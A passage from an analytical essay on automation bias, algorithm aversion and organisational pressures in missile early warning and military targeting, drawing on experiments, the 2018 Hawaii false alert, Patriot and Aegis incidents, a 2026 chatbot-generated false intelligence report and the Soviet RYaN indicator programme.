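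A better aid can still improve results overall, even if its operator becomes complacent. Suppose one aid is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and its operator catches eight of the errors, so two get through. A better aid is wrong in one case out of 100, but its complacent operator catches only one error in five, so on average 0.8 errors get through. A planner who assumed the operator would still catch four errors in five would expect 0.2, and would underestimate the risk by a factor of four. Risk models that multiply a machine's failure rate by a fixed failure rate for the human check can underestimate risk in this way.

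Trust can also build up quickly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The experiment had no group that began with wrong suggestions, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from the first ten cases. Experience helped these radiologists, but among the pilots that Mosier's team studied, the experienced ones were more prone to errors of omission.

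### Aircraft identification and a simulated nuclear crisis

Most of this evidence comes from cockpits and hospitals. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested a military task in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had ten rounds of seven or ten seconds each, with part of the aircraft hidden. They gave an answer, received advice and could then change it. The advice came from either an AI system or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing. Some rounds offered no advice.

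People switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. After advice from the AI system, the chance of switching was 20% for those who knew least about AI, 25% for those with a moderate background in it, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion to AI among novices, overconfidence among people who know a little, and better judgement among those who know more.

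The curve is fairly shallow. Switching also does not always show bias, because someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants got an average of 2.65 out of five right, barely better than guessing. A person who is nearly guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser who has had "extensive testing and training". But the experimenters had chosen at random whether the advice would be right or wrong, so it was no better than a guess, and the participants could not have known that.

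Kahn and colleagues compared errors as well as switching. In 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. From the earlier survey, conducted in 2022, they selected 702 people of similar age who had also attended university. Their main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to verify the answer.

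| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the AI advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The third row best shows how often people followed wrong advice, because it leaves out the rounds in which the advice was right. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. On this measure, the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice.

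The paper reports two sets of figures for switching in general. The rates are 23% for the public and 14% for the cadets in its descriptive statistics, but 11.6% and 6.5% in its discussion of the results. The cadets switched less in both sets. The error rates in the table are a separate measure.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference, though five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The groups also differed in nationality and the year they took the survey, and 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the public.

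The last row of the table needs more caution because it probably includes many people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues call these cases algorithm aversion and conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. If so, the public rejected good advice about nine times out of ten, since their 718 cases came from 1,592 rounds, of which only about 800 can have included correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

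An undergraduate thesis studied a decision closer to the one a president might face. Its 113 participants went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI system. After each of the first four crises, everyone learned what North Korea had done.

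In the fifth crisis the indicators looked mild, but the supposed AI system put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Of the people who had seen it perform well four times, 31.4% ordered a strike, compared with 8.8% of those who had no AI advice and 9.1% of those who had earlier seen the system raise one obviously unreasonable alarm.

The increase is large, but in a sample this small it depends on the choices of roughly a dozen people. About two thirds of the participants said they had no relevant expertise, and only one scenario tested the effect. No group received the same advice from a human expert, so the thesis's author accepts that participants may have been deferring to a confident adviser rather than to a machine. Some deference might even have been reasonable. The assessment used the same 25 indicators that the participants could see, but it would still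 be useful if the system interpreted them better than a hurried non-expert. Four good results are weak evidence that it does, especially when the decision is whether to start a nuclear war.

### Algorithm aversion and the cry-wolf effect

People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an automated recommendation that deserves to be followed. Kahn and colleagues believe the crew of the USS Vincennes did this in 1988. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people distrust a system more after seeing it fail, even if it is normally very reliable. They also found that people who did well in practice were less likely to take advice. Participants with no correct practice answers switched their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. It is sensible for people who are good at a task to rely on themselves,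 but this becomes aversion when the machine is better at the task than they are.

Frequent false alarms can teach people to ignore an early warning system, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. Even one may be enough, since in the thesis on nuclear crises a single unreasonable alarm brought the rate of strikes back to about the level of the group without AI advice. The participants who had seen that alarm were right to be sceptical, because the final alarm was also unjustified. But they never received a genuine alarm, so the experiment cannot show whether they had learned to judge the system's advice or only to disregard it.

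Real crews face the same ambiguity. None of the missile detections that American duty officers discussed in 1979 was an attack, so an officer who examined each one carefully would have had the same record as one who dismissed them all out of habit. The difference would appear only in a real attack, or in a crisis severe enough to make an alarm credible, when a habit of dismissal that had worked for years would be badly wrong.

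The same warning system can encourage both complacency and the cry-wolf effect. A more sensitive sensor misses fewer dangers but raises more false alarms, so the crew has better reason to trust a quiet screen and less reason to trust an alarm. If they take both lessons too far, they will trust the system too much when the screen is quiet and stop looking for danger, but trust it too little when an alarm sounds and stop believing the danger is real.

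### From survey participants to crews and presidents

Horowitz and Kahn defend surveying the public by arguing that fairly junior military personnel, rather than White House officials, would identify aircraft with a decision aid. The argument is reasonable for that task, since survey participants and a warning crew both have to classify an object very quickly with a machine's help. The results are good evidence that some people will abandon a correct judgement when a machine contradicts it, and that how often they do so varies from group to group.

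The surveys do not provide an error rate for a missile warning crew. The participants worked alone, had no telephone and had known the system for only a few minutes. They also answered before receiving any advice, which gave them a judgement of their own to defend. A warning crew often starts with the system's output, so the surveys may underestimate how strongly an alarm affects what people see next. But crews can also compare sensors and call other posts, as American officers did successfully in 1980. The design also left out errors of omission, because participants had no chance to notice something the aid had missed.

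A president hears the officers' conclusion without seeing the data, and has to decide both whether an attack is real and what to do about it. If a crew has accepted a false alarm too readily, the president may mistake the error for the considered view of experienced people. An aircraft-identification survey cannot show how a leader would respond to such a report.

The nuclear thesis gives reasons why the effect could be smaller or larger in a real crisis. Leaders might make more effort when so much is at stake, and they may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But they would also be under far more stress and have more complicated evidence to weigh, and their officers might have had years of good experience with the system.

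When a crew accepts a false alarm, the main cause may be standard procedures rather than individual psychology. Kahn and colleagues point out that these procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who followed such a procedure would be obeying orders, and the senior people who wrote it would have made the mistake.

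## How organisations make a warning hard to dispute

Someone who has checked an alarm and thinks it is probably false still has to tell a person who can stop the response. Many doubts never reach that person. The procedure may have no step for raising doubts, or an officer may expect to suffer for raising them. Often the person with the doubt is an analyst several levels below the commander, and the doubt is left out as the report is passed up.

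### Procedures that leave no place for doubt

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent an alert to phones and broadcasters across the state, saying that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. There was no missile, but the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same channels. A state inquiry and a report by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasters and phone networks, reconstructed what the agency did in that time.

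The error began with an unannounced drill at a change of shift. A supervisor telephoned the incoming crew, posing as an officer of US Pacific Command, and played a recording. It opened and closed with the word "exercise" repeated three times, but it contained the line "this is not a drill" from the script for a real attack. One officer later wrote that he heard that line but missed the word "exercise". His colleagues understood that it was a drill, but he could send the alert without their agreement. He chose it from a menu and clicked "yes" when prompted to confirm.

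| Time | What the agency did | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 8:07–8:10 | Realised the mistake and confirmed with Pacific Command that there had been no launch | 3 |
| 8:10–8:27 | Cancelled the alert, telephoned other officials, posted on social media, and decided to send a correction to phones and broadcasters | 17 |
| 8:27–8:31 | Checked with FEMA, the federal emergency agency, that it could use those channels | 4 |
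| 8:31–8:45 | Wrote and sent the correction | 14 |

Officials therefore knew within about three minutes that the alarm was false, and spent the next 35 minutes finding a way to tell the public. The cancellation, sent at 8:12, stopped the alert from going to more phones but sent no new message to those that had already received it. The FCC found that the agency had a template for the alert but no template or procedure for a correction. The state's inquiry focused on the officer, who had mistaken drills for real events at least twice before, which helps explain the false alert but not why the correction took so long.

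In Hawaii, the missing procedure caused problems even though nobody at the agency was still defending the alarm. Challenging an alarm is harder for an officer whose colleagues still believe it.

American missile warning crews have a formal way to express doubt: they can report no confidence in a threat. The advisers on the president's call have less opportunity to express doubt because they speak only if asked.

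### Unequal blame

The threshold for acting on an alarm, F / (F + M), depends on the country's losses from a false alarm (F) and from a miss (M). If f is an officer's blame for passing on a false alarm and m the blame for holding back a true one, the officer's own threshold is f / (f + m), which may be very different from the country's.

Suppose an officer expects a mild rebuke for passing on a false alarm, and something 99 times worse for holding back a true one. The officer will then pass on any alarm with more than a 1% chance of being true, even one that is 95% likely to be false. That can be good for the country if someone higher up has time to check. It is dangerous if the officer doesn't mention that the alarm is probably false. A written doubt would be evidence against the officer if the attack turned out to be real, so the safest course for the officer is to forward the alarm without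 comment. Superiors may then assume that the officer believes it.

Hindsight makes a warning harder to dispute. *The Possibility of Distributed Decision Making*, by Baruch Fischhoff and Stephen Johnson, describes how people who know the outcome of a decision exaggerate how obvious it was beforehand, and so judge the decision-maker too harshly. If an officer dismissed an alarm and the attack turned out to be real, the reasons for doubting it would look like excuses. An officer who rightly stops a false alarm may get no credit, because nothing happens.

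Blame can also discourage people from raising an alarm. In March 2009, Italian authorities reported a laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, for spreading panic after he forecast an earthquake that did not come. About a week later, an earthquake killed some 300 people in nearby L'Aquila. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the reassuring assessment they had given beforehand, though appeal judges later cleared the scientists. In Hawaii, the state dismissed the officer who had sent the alert, and the head of the agency resigned. People in these jobs can reasonably conclude that it is safest to do what their superiors expect, which for a missile warning crew usually means following the checklist.

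Accountability can silence people, but the airline pilots in Mosier's study who felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more often. The effect probably depends on whether people expect others to judge how carefully they checked or only the outcome. Fischhoff and Johnson object to the label "operator error" because many of these errors arise from the way a system and its operators interact. They add that when designers aim for a system that never fails, operators are likely to be blamed if it proves impossible to use as intended.

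### Knowledge without authority

Large organisations separate the people who understand the evidence from the people who can act on it. Fischhoff and Johnson call this distributed decision-making, which they define as any situation where the people who shape a decision do not fully share the information behind it. Such an organisation depends on a shared model, which is each member's picture of what is happening outside and of what the others know and believe. The picture is always incomplete, and people who talk to each other frequently tend to overestimate how much of it they share.

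In February 2026, during the American war with Iran, a missile struck an Iranian school and killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, relaying a Los Angeles Times report, says investigators found two central failures. The military had missed an intelligence analyst's note identifying the site as a school, and its systems did not exchange data. Although this was a targeting decision rather than an early warning, the analyst was in the same position as a warning officer who knows that an alarm is wrong. The analyst had written down the correct information, but it did not reach the people who approved the strike.

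Senior officers may believe they understand the evidence because they once did the job. Fischhoff and Johnson think this experience helps a commander interpret subordinates' reports, but warn that it can create an illusion of understanding when equipment changes quickly. A general who learned to read radar screens thirty years ago may not know which questions to ask about software that now classifies the detections.

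Secrecy limits who can check a report. An expert who could recognise a ship's cargo from its paperwork may not be cleared to see the intercepted messages that made the cargo look suspicious. Secrecy also keeps one crew from learning about another's mistakes. The Soviet Union did not disclose the false alarm that Stanislav Petrov judged correctly in 1983, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s. Officers who have never heard of a false alarm on their own equipment have less reason to suspect one.

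Doubt can stay hidden even when everyone with the relevant knowledge is on the same call. Fischhoff and Johnson describe pluralistic ignorance, in which people wrongly believe that they are the only ones who disagree. If five officers privately doubt an alarm and each waits for someone else to speak, each will take the others' silence for agreement. Groups whose members have had the same training and experience are also more likely to share a misconception, and they grow more confident when they find that they agree. Fischhoff and Johnson call the result an intellectual common-mode failure, the human counterpart of a common-cause failure in machines. They expect people who think differently to have a hard time in such an organisation.

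They drew these points from laboratory psychology and experience with many kinds of organisation, and called their own recommendations speculations. The individual effects are well established, but their size in a missile warning conference is a matter of judgement.

### Uncertainty absorption

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. Organisations cannot avoid this, because no president could read every sensor record. But the person who receives the conclusion can do little to test it beyond checking whether it is consistent with itself and with other reports, and must otherwise trust whoever wrote it. March and Simon noted that this gives influence to the people who summarise the evidence, since everyone above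 them treats their judgements as facts.

Summarising intelligence even a few times can hide much of the doubt about it. Suppose one analyst is 80% sure that a document describes a certain machine part. A second, assuming this is right, is 80% sure the part is meant for a nuclear programme. A third, assuming both are right, is 80% sure the part is on a particular ship. The chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If each analyst reports only a conclusion, without the probability, the commander reads that a ship is carrying nuclear components. A commander who would have hesitated at 51% then has no reason to hesitate, even though no analyst lied or was careless.

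Caveats are hard to keep in a report. Fischhoff and Johnson point out that they clutter a display that always shows them, and people tend to lose them anyway when combining several reports. If the display shows them only on request, decision-makers who want a clear answer may forget to ask. One widely used military system required separate ratings for a report's reliability and its validity, but its users did not distinguish between the two, so a commander could see both ratings and still not know what the analyst had been unsure about.

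#### The report on a Chinese ship

Software can now draw the conclusion and write the report as well. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

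The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* gives further details from CNN's sources. An analyst at the Pacific branch of US Special Operations Command, in Hawaii, gave a chatbot classified signals intelligence and open information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into an intelligence report, which went out across the military. Troops prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the underlying intelligence and found the mistake.

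This account comes from four unnamed CNN sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. No one has said publicly what the cargo actually was. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* adds that there is no information about what checks the report went through before reaching the people planning the operation, or about whether the analyst knew the chatbot had made a mistake. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, acknowledges that it is also unclear how officials found the error.

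Keating nevertheless says the incident appears to be a textbook example of automation bias. That may be right, but the evidence doesn't show whether the analyst skipped a check or had nothing to check the answer against. The evidence for uncertainty absorption is stronger, because the second use of AI put a doubtful reading of a manifest into the standard format of an intelligence report. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain how uncertain their sources were. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

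The claims also grew stronger in the news coverage. CNN's opening lines mention components of a nuclear weapons programme, while TechRadar's headline describes a ship with "nuclear arms on board". The claim that the report "almost started a war" was one source's opinion, but The Indian Express's headline stated it as fact. Boarding a Chinese ship would have been a serious act, but nobody knows how China would have responded.

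Somebody did dispute the report in time, but CNN's sources described conditions that make disputing a report harder, including pressure on analysts to produce reports faster and the lack of a single set of rules for using AI. If the check that stopped the operation was a required step, the organisation worked, though dangerously late, but it may just have been lucky that one official was curious.

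### When other things depend on the system

A warning system is easier to challenge while it is still a proposal than once it is working, because by then much else depends on it. *The Evolution of Command and Control Systems* (Fischhoff and Johnson, 1986) describes how complex technical systems develop in stages, from a concept of how to meet a possible challenge to an operational version that responds to real crises. It applies this account to the National Command Authority, the system for controlling nuclear weapons in the United States or the Soviet Union. The account is meant partly to identify why the people involved with a system disagree.

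In missile warning, the same doubt can mean different things at different stages. Suppose an engineer believes that one kind of sunlight reflection can look like a rocket plume. During design, this is a technical problem for colleagues to solve. During construction, it threatens a contract and a delivery date. Once the satellites are in service, it implies that an alarm may be false and that a war plan relying on the alarm may be unsafe. A general may then take the engineer's point about reflections as an objection to the plan.

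The most important use of American missile warning is to give leaders the option of launching the silo missiles before an attack lands. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that replacing these missiles would cost about $141 billion. Some supporters defend the silos on other grounds, arguing that they force an enemy to use up hundreds of warheads. But anyone who says in public that leaders should not launch on a warning alone undermines one of the arguments for the replacement programme, and the jobs and promotions that depend on it.

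A country whose nuclear weapons are vulnerable has the most to lose if an attack goes undetected, so it depends most heavily on its warnings. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) expect states that fear losing their ability to retaliate to be the most willing to accept risky automation. They also warn that badly designed automation can make early warning harder for users to understand. Fear of losing the ability to retaliate would therefore make a government both more willing to automate its warnings and reluctant to hear that they are unreliable.

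The UK Post Office is the clearest case of an institution defending its computers. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how its faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. The software reported money missing from their accounts, and Post Office managers accepted that hundreds of them had turned to theft, despite substantial evidence that the system was at fault. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the people running branches had little access to the data that might have provided it. Each conviction also made a fault harder to admit, because doing so would have cast doubt on all the earlier convictions.

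Operators sometimes know about faults that the organisation does not acknowledge. Fischhoff and Johnson argue that many fail-safe systems work only because their operators have learned, by trial and error, to handle problems that are not supposed to happen. If the organisation officially holds that the system does not fail, operators may have to hide this knowledge and may get no money for record-keeping or realistic exercises. An upgrade can then make their knowledge obsolete without anyone in charge realising it existed. Leaders who see no recorded faults can trust the system in good faith, and an officer who reports a fault will sound alarmist.

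### Patriot and Aegis

Two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, show how much an organisation's choices matter. Both use radar to detect and identify aircraft and missiles, and to guide interceptors towards them. According to Kahn and colleagues, both can fire without human input while an operator supervises, but the Army and Navy have run them very differently.

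During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. An American pilot also attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. In a 2005 review of Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, attributed the three incidents to a series of human and mechanical failures. It found that the system's operating philosophy, displays and software did not suit the mission.

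Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because a crew facing a ballistic missile has very little time to decide. But in Iraq in 2003, the board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine Iraqi missile attacks that Patriot engaged, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. At that ratio, even a small error rate would produce false alarms about friendly aircraft, so crews needed to be much more willing to doubt them.

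Kahn and colleagues cite criticism that Patriot crews' training consisted of rote drills, with little practice in judgement, and that crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. In some of the incidents, Patriot misidentified an aircraft while not in automatic mode, and a human operator confirmed the engagement.

According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The battery was operating on its own because its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. Anyone who doubted the identification would have had few ways to check it.

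Patriot's reputation also made it harder to doubt. Kahn and colleagues write that its success in the 1991 Gulf War contributed to the operators' trust. That success was disputed. The GAO reported in 1992 that only about 9% of Patriot's engagements had the strongest kind of evidence that a warhead was destroyed. The crews of 2003 may therefore have trusted the system more than its record justified.

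| | Army: Patriot | Navy: Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Normal practice | Automatic engagement by default | Several qualified sailors help to identify each contact, and can do so manually even in automatic mode |
| Attitude in training | React quickly and trust the system | Equipment may be faulty, and the watch crew is responsible |
| Fatal error | Operators accepted a wrong identification (2003) | The crew misread correct data (1988) |

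The Navy's approach has not prevented disaster either. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

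The comparison is useful, but it rests on a few incidents, fifteen years apart and in different kinds of fighting, so it cannot show which service's approach is safer. Some of the evidence for the Navy's scepticism comes from a 1991 training manual, which may reflect what the Navy learned from the Vincennes incident rather than what the ship's crew had been taught.

The manual also shows that distrusting a machine does not always make people slower to shoot. It warns that the equipment for telling friend from foe may be faulty, and advises getting as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, the crew must assume that the contact is an enemy, however much they doubt the equipment.

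### Can an organisation reward doubt?

Researchers disagree about whether organisations can overcome these pressures. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will produce serious accidents however well people run them. These technologies are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, so one event follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Adding safeguards can make matters worse because each one makes the system more complex.

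Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested this theory on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One of his cases concerns the missile warning radar at Thule in Greenland. To guard against a false report that the Soviet Union had destroyed the radar, the Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling nearby to confirm that the base was still there. In January 1968 the bomber on this mission caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. None produced a nuclear explosion. But if one had, or if the aircraft had hit the base and cut its communications, the accident could have looked like a Soviet attack, even though the bomber was there to prevent that mistake.

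Sagan added organisational interests to Perrow's theory. Commanders want to protect their budgets, autonomy and reputations, so they may classify an accident as secret, blame a junior operator or record a near miss as proof that the safeguards worked. Each response hides the fault from the next crew. He later argued, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), that extra checks can also make people less careful, because each checker assumes that another will catch the error. A false alarm passed by three inattentive reviewers then looks more credible than one nobody has reviewed.

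High-reliability theorists reached more hopeful conclusions by studying organisations that do dangerous work with few serious accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts reported that even the most junior sailor on the deck of an American aircraft carrier had a duty to halt flight operations if they saw a danger, without asking a superior first. The sailor would not be punished for being wrong and might be publicly praised for being right. This removes the unequal blame that keeps other people quiet. *The Arrogance of Optimism* (1995), by Martin Landau and Donald Chisholm, recounts how a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on deck. Aircraft in the air had to divert to bases on land until the crew found it, and the next day he was commended at a ceremony.

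Sagan counts a near miss as a failure that happened to stop short of disaster, while a high-reliability theorist can count it as an error that the organisation caught. La Porte objected in 1994 that he and his colleagues had never claimed that good organisation could prevent every accident. He said they had described how some organisations behaved, without promising that others could copy them.

How an error was discovered helps to show which theory fits in some cases. In June 1980, American officers recognised a false alarm within minutes by using data and telephone lines that their procedures provided, which supports the high-reliability view. But the faulty chip had gone undetected until then, the kind of hidden weakness that Perrow and Sagan expect. The two theories can both be right about the same organisation, because good habits at a command post do not remove equipment faults.

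A missile warning centre might not be able to become as reliable as a carrier deck. Carrier crews launch and recover aircraft many times a day and see at once whether they were right to stop. Stopping usually wastes some fuel and causes a delay. Missile warning crews have never seen a real attack, so they cannot learn from experience how often their doubts would be mistaken, and under launch on warning the country could lose its silo missiles if it delayed. The Vincennes belonged to the same Navy as the carriers, so the habit of rewarding doubt in one part of a service does not necessarily spread to the rest.

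## How a system's causal model limits what an alarm can mean

Every early warning system relies on a causal model, a set of assumptions about what causes the danger and what signs come before it. In missile warning, the model is that an enemy leader orders an attack, rocket motors give off heat at launch, and warheads land about half an hour later. Engineers and analysts settle most of these assumptions years before an alarm sounds, and the officer on duty may never see them written down. The officer can doubt the instrument readings and still take the causal model for granted.

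### Where the causal model sits

The choice of sensors is part of a system's causal model. Governments put infrared satellites into orbit because they expected a nuclear attack to arrive by missile. The satellites would not detect a bomb in the hold of a cargo ship, so the absence of an alarm rules out only a missile attack.

The categories on the display further narrow what an alarm can mean. An American warning crew that suspects a training launch or a recording of an exercise has to report this as a level of confidence that an attack is under way. Officers who hear "no confidence" learn that the crew doubts the threat, but they have to ask what the crew thinks is happening.

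Thresholds and rules depend on assumptions too. NORAD, for example, was willing to count the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack because it assumed that saboteurs might strike before the missiles did. In June 1980 officers rejected a false alarm partly because the numbers on their screens did not fit the pattern they expected from a Soviet attack. They were right, but if the Soviet Union had attacked in an unexpected way, the same reasoning could have led them to dismiss a real warning.

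Most checks on an alarm test whether the reading is accurate. A technician can confirm that the sensor works, a second sensor can confirm that something is there, and a colleague can confirm that nobody has misread the screen. Even if all three succeed, the crew still has only the cause that the designers assumed, and no check has compared it with any other. A duty officer can telephone a radar site in a minute, but has no similar way to test an assumption about why an enemy would launch.

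### The missing hypothesis

An invented example shows how much an omitted explanation can matter. Suppose a screen shows a clean track of several missiles, and the system's designers allowed for only two explanations, an attack and sensor noise. Before the alarm, the probability of an attack was 1 in 100,000. An attack would produce such a track 90% of the time, while noise would do so only 1 time in 10 million.

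The officer compares the explanations by multiplying the prior probability of each by the chance that it would produce the track. The result is 0.000009 for an attack and about 0.0000001 for noise. An attack is therefore about 90 times as likely as noise, which gives it a probability of about 99%.

Now suppose somebody may have fed test data into the live system. The prior probability of this is 1 in 10,000, and because tests imitate attacks, test data would also produce the track 90% of the time. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.00009, ten times the figure for an attack.

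| Explanation | Probability before the alarm | Chance of producing this track | Probability afterwards, two explanations | Probability afterwards, three explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 | 98.9% | 9.1% |
| Sensor noise | Nearly 1 | 1 in 10 million | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Test data in the live system | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | Not considered | 90.8% |

The track is the same in both cases. Bayes' rule divides probability only among the listed explanations, so updating cannot make an unlisted one more probable.

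Checking the sensor can make the error worse. Suppose a technician finds the sensor healthy, which makes noise a hundred times less likely. If attack and noise are the only explanations considered, the probability of an attack rises from 99% to 99.99%. If test data is also considered, the probability stays at about 9%, because test data would pass through a healthy sensor just as real data would. The officer needs a check that distinguishes test data from an attack, such as calling the people who run the tests. If they report no stray test data, and would overlook it only 1 time in 20, the probability of an attack rises to about 66%.

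A missing cause can matter even if it is rare. If test data reached the live system as rarely as an attack happened, 1 time in 100,000, including it in the model would cut the probability of an attack from 99% to about 50%. In a crisis that had already raised the probability of an attack to 1 in 100, leaving it out would make almost no difference, unless the crisis also led to more exercises and test data. The omission does most harm in ordinary times, when strange mistakes are more common than attacks. American officers faced this problem in 1979, when a training tape put a simulated attack on their screens.

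### How analysts build an indicator list

In a warning system that relies on indicators, the list of indicators sets out much of the causal model. Cynthia Grabo, a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense for 30 years, traced these lists to the late 1940s in *Warning Intelligence* (Grabo, 1987). The Soviet blockade of Berlin and other threats led small, informal groups to list activities that might precede a war. Analysts called a sighting of one of these activities an indication. Grabo thought the word well chosen because an indication is a symptom of what may be coming, not a certainty. After North Korea surprised the United States by invading the South in 1950, an interagency Watch Committee began meeting weekly, and it lasted until 1975.

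A warning sign is informative only to someone who has some idea of what could cause it. According to Grabo, studies of warning failures often blame poor analysis rather than a shortage of information. Even when information was short, this was sometimes because analysts had misjudged the threat and so had not used the means they had to find out more. Her example is Pearl Harbor, where the available reconnaissance could have searched for the Japanese fleet. The causal model therefore affects which evidence analysts collect as well as how they interpret it. Grabo also points out that a lot of apparent confirmation can make analysts sceptical, because an enemy planning a surprise would try to hide it. Two analysts with different ideas about the enemy could draw opposite conclusions from the same reports.

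In the late 1970s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid for a computer system that would have made such assumptions easier to see. Its designers spent about two months at military warning centres and described their plan in *Indications and Warning Analysis Management System (IWAMS)* (Clarkson, Krasno and Kidd, 1980). They divided an analyst's work into monitoring events, recognising a threat and projecting what might follow. Analysts would record their reasoning in twelve linked types of diagram and compare new reports with those diagrams. The designers wanted this record because people forget how they used to see a situation once they have learned more about it. With the record, analysts could criticise an earlier picture of the situation and build a new one.

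The diagrams would have made the causal model easier to challenge than one built into a sensor. But Clarkson and colleagues also planned to measure analysts' work, partly by their backlog and partly by how far they related new data to the established steps and methods. An analyst who thought the diagrams described the wrong threat would have had to rebuild them while unread reports piled up, so these measures could have discouraged analysts from challenging the model.

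### Operation RYaN and its premise

The Soviet Operation RYaN, named after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, is an example of analysts building an indicator list around a single explanation. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990), the fullest declassified American account, describes the KGB's premise that the United States might be inclined to launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of his officers that the new American administration was actively preparing for war.

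In earlier Soviet doctrine, a nuclear war would generally develop in stages, from a political crisis to conventional fighting to nuclear weapons. A surprise attack might skip those stages, so the absence of a crisis became less reassuring.

The premise had some basis in fact. No Soviet bombers were ready for immediate take-off, and most missile submarines were in port. The Soviets calculated that the Pershing II missiles NATO was about to deploy in West Germany would leave only about eight minutes' warning of a strike on Moscow. The Board notes that the missiles could not have reached Moscow from their planned sites, but Soviet allies believed they had a longer range. Soviet leaders had reason to feel vulnerable, but they could infer little from this about whether anyone planned to attack.

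In February 1983 the KGB sent its London office instructions for detecting NATO's preparations for an attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was secretly working for Britain, later published them with the historian Christopher Andrew in *Comrade Kryuchkov's Instructions* (1991). *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers had to find possible evacuation sites, check how much blood the blood banks held, and watch the heads of churches and banks. The KGB expected an attack to come seven to ten days after NATO's preliminary decision, and wanted a report every two weeks even if there was nothing new.

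One of the signs, the price of blood, could not work as intended in Britain because donors there are unpaid, as E-International Relations' *Did Oleg Gordievsky's Espionage Hasten the End of the Cold War?* points out.

### What the indicators could and could not show

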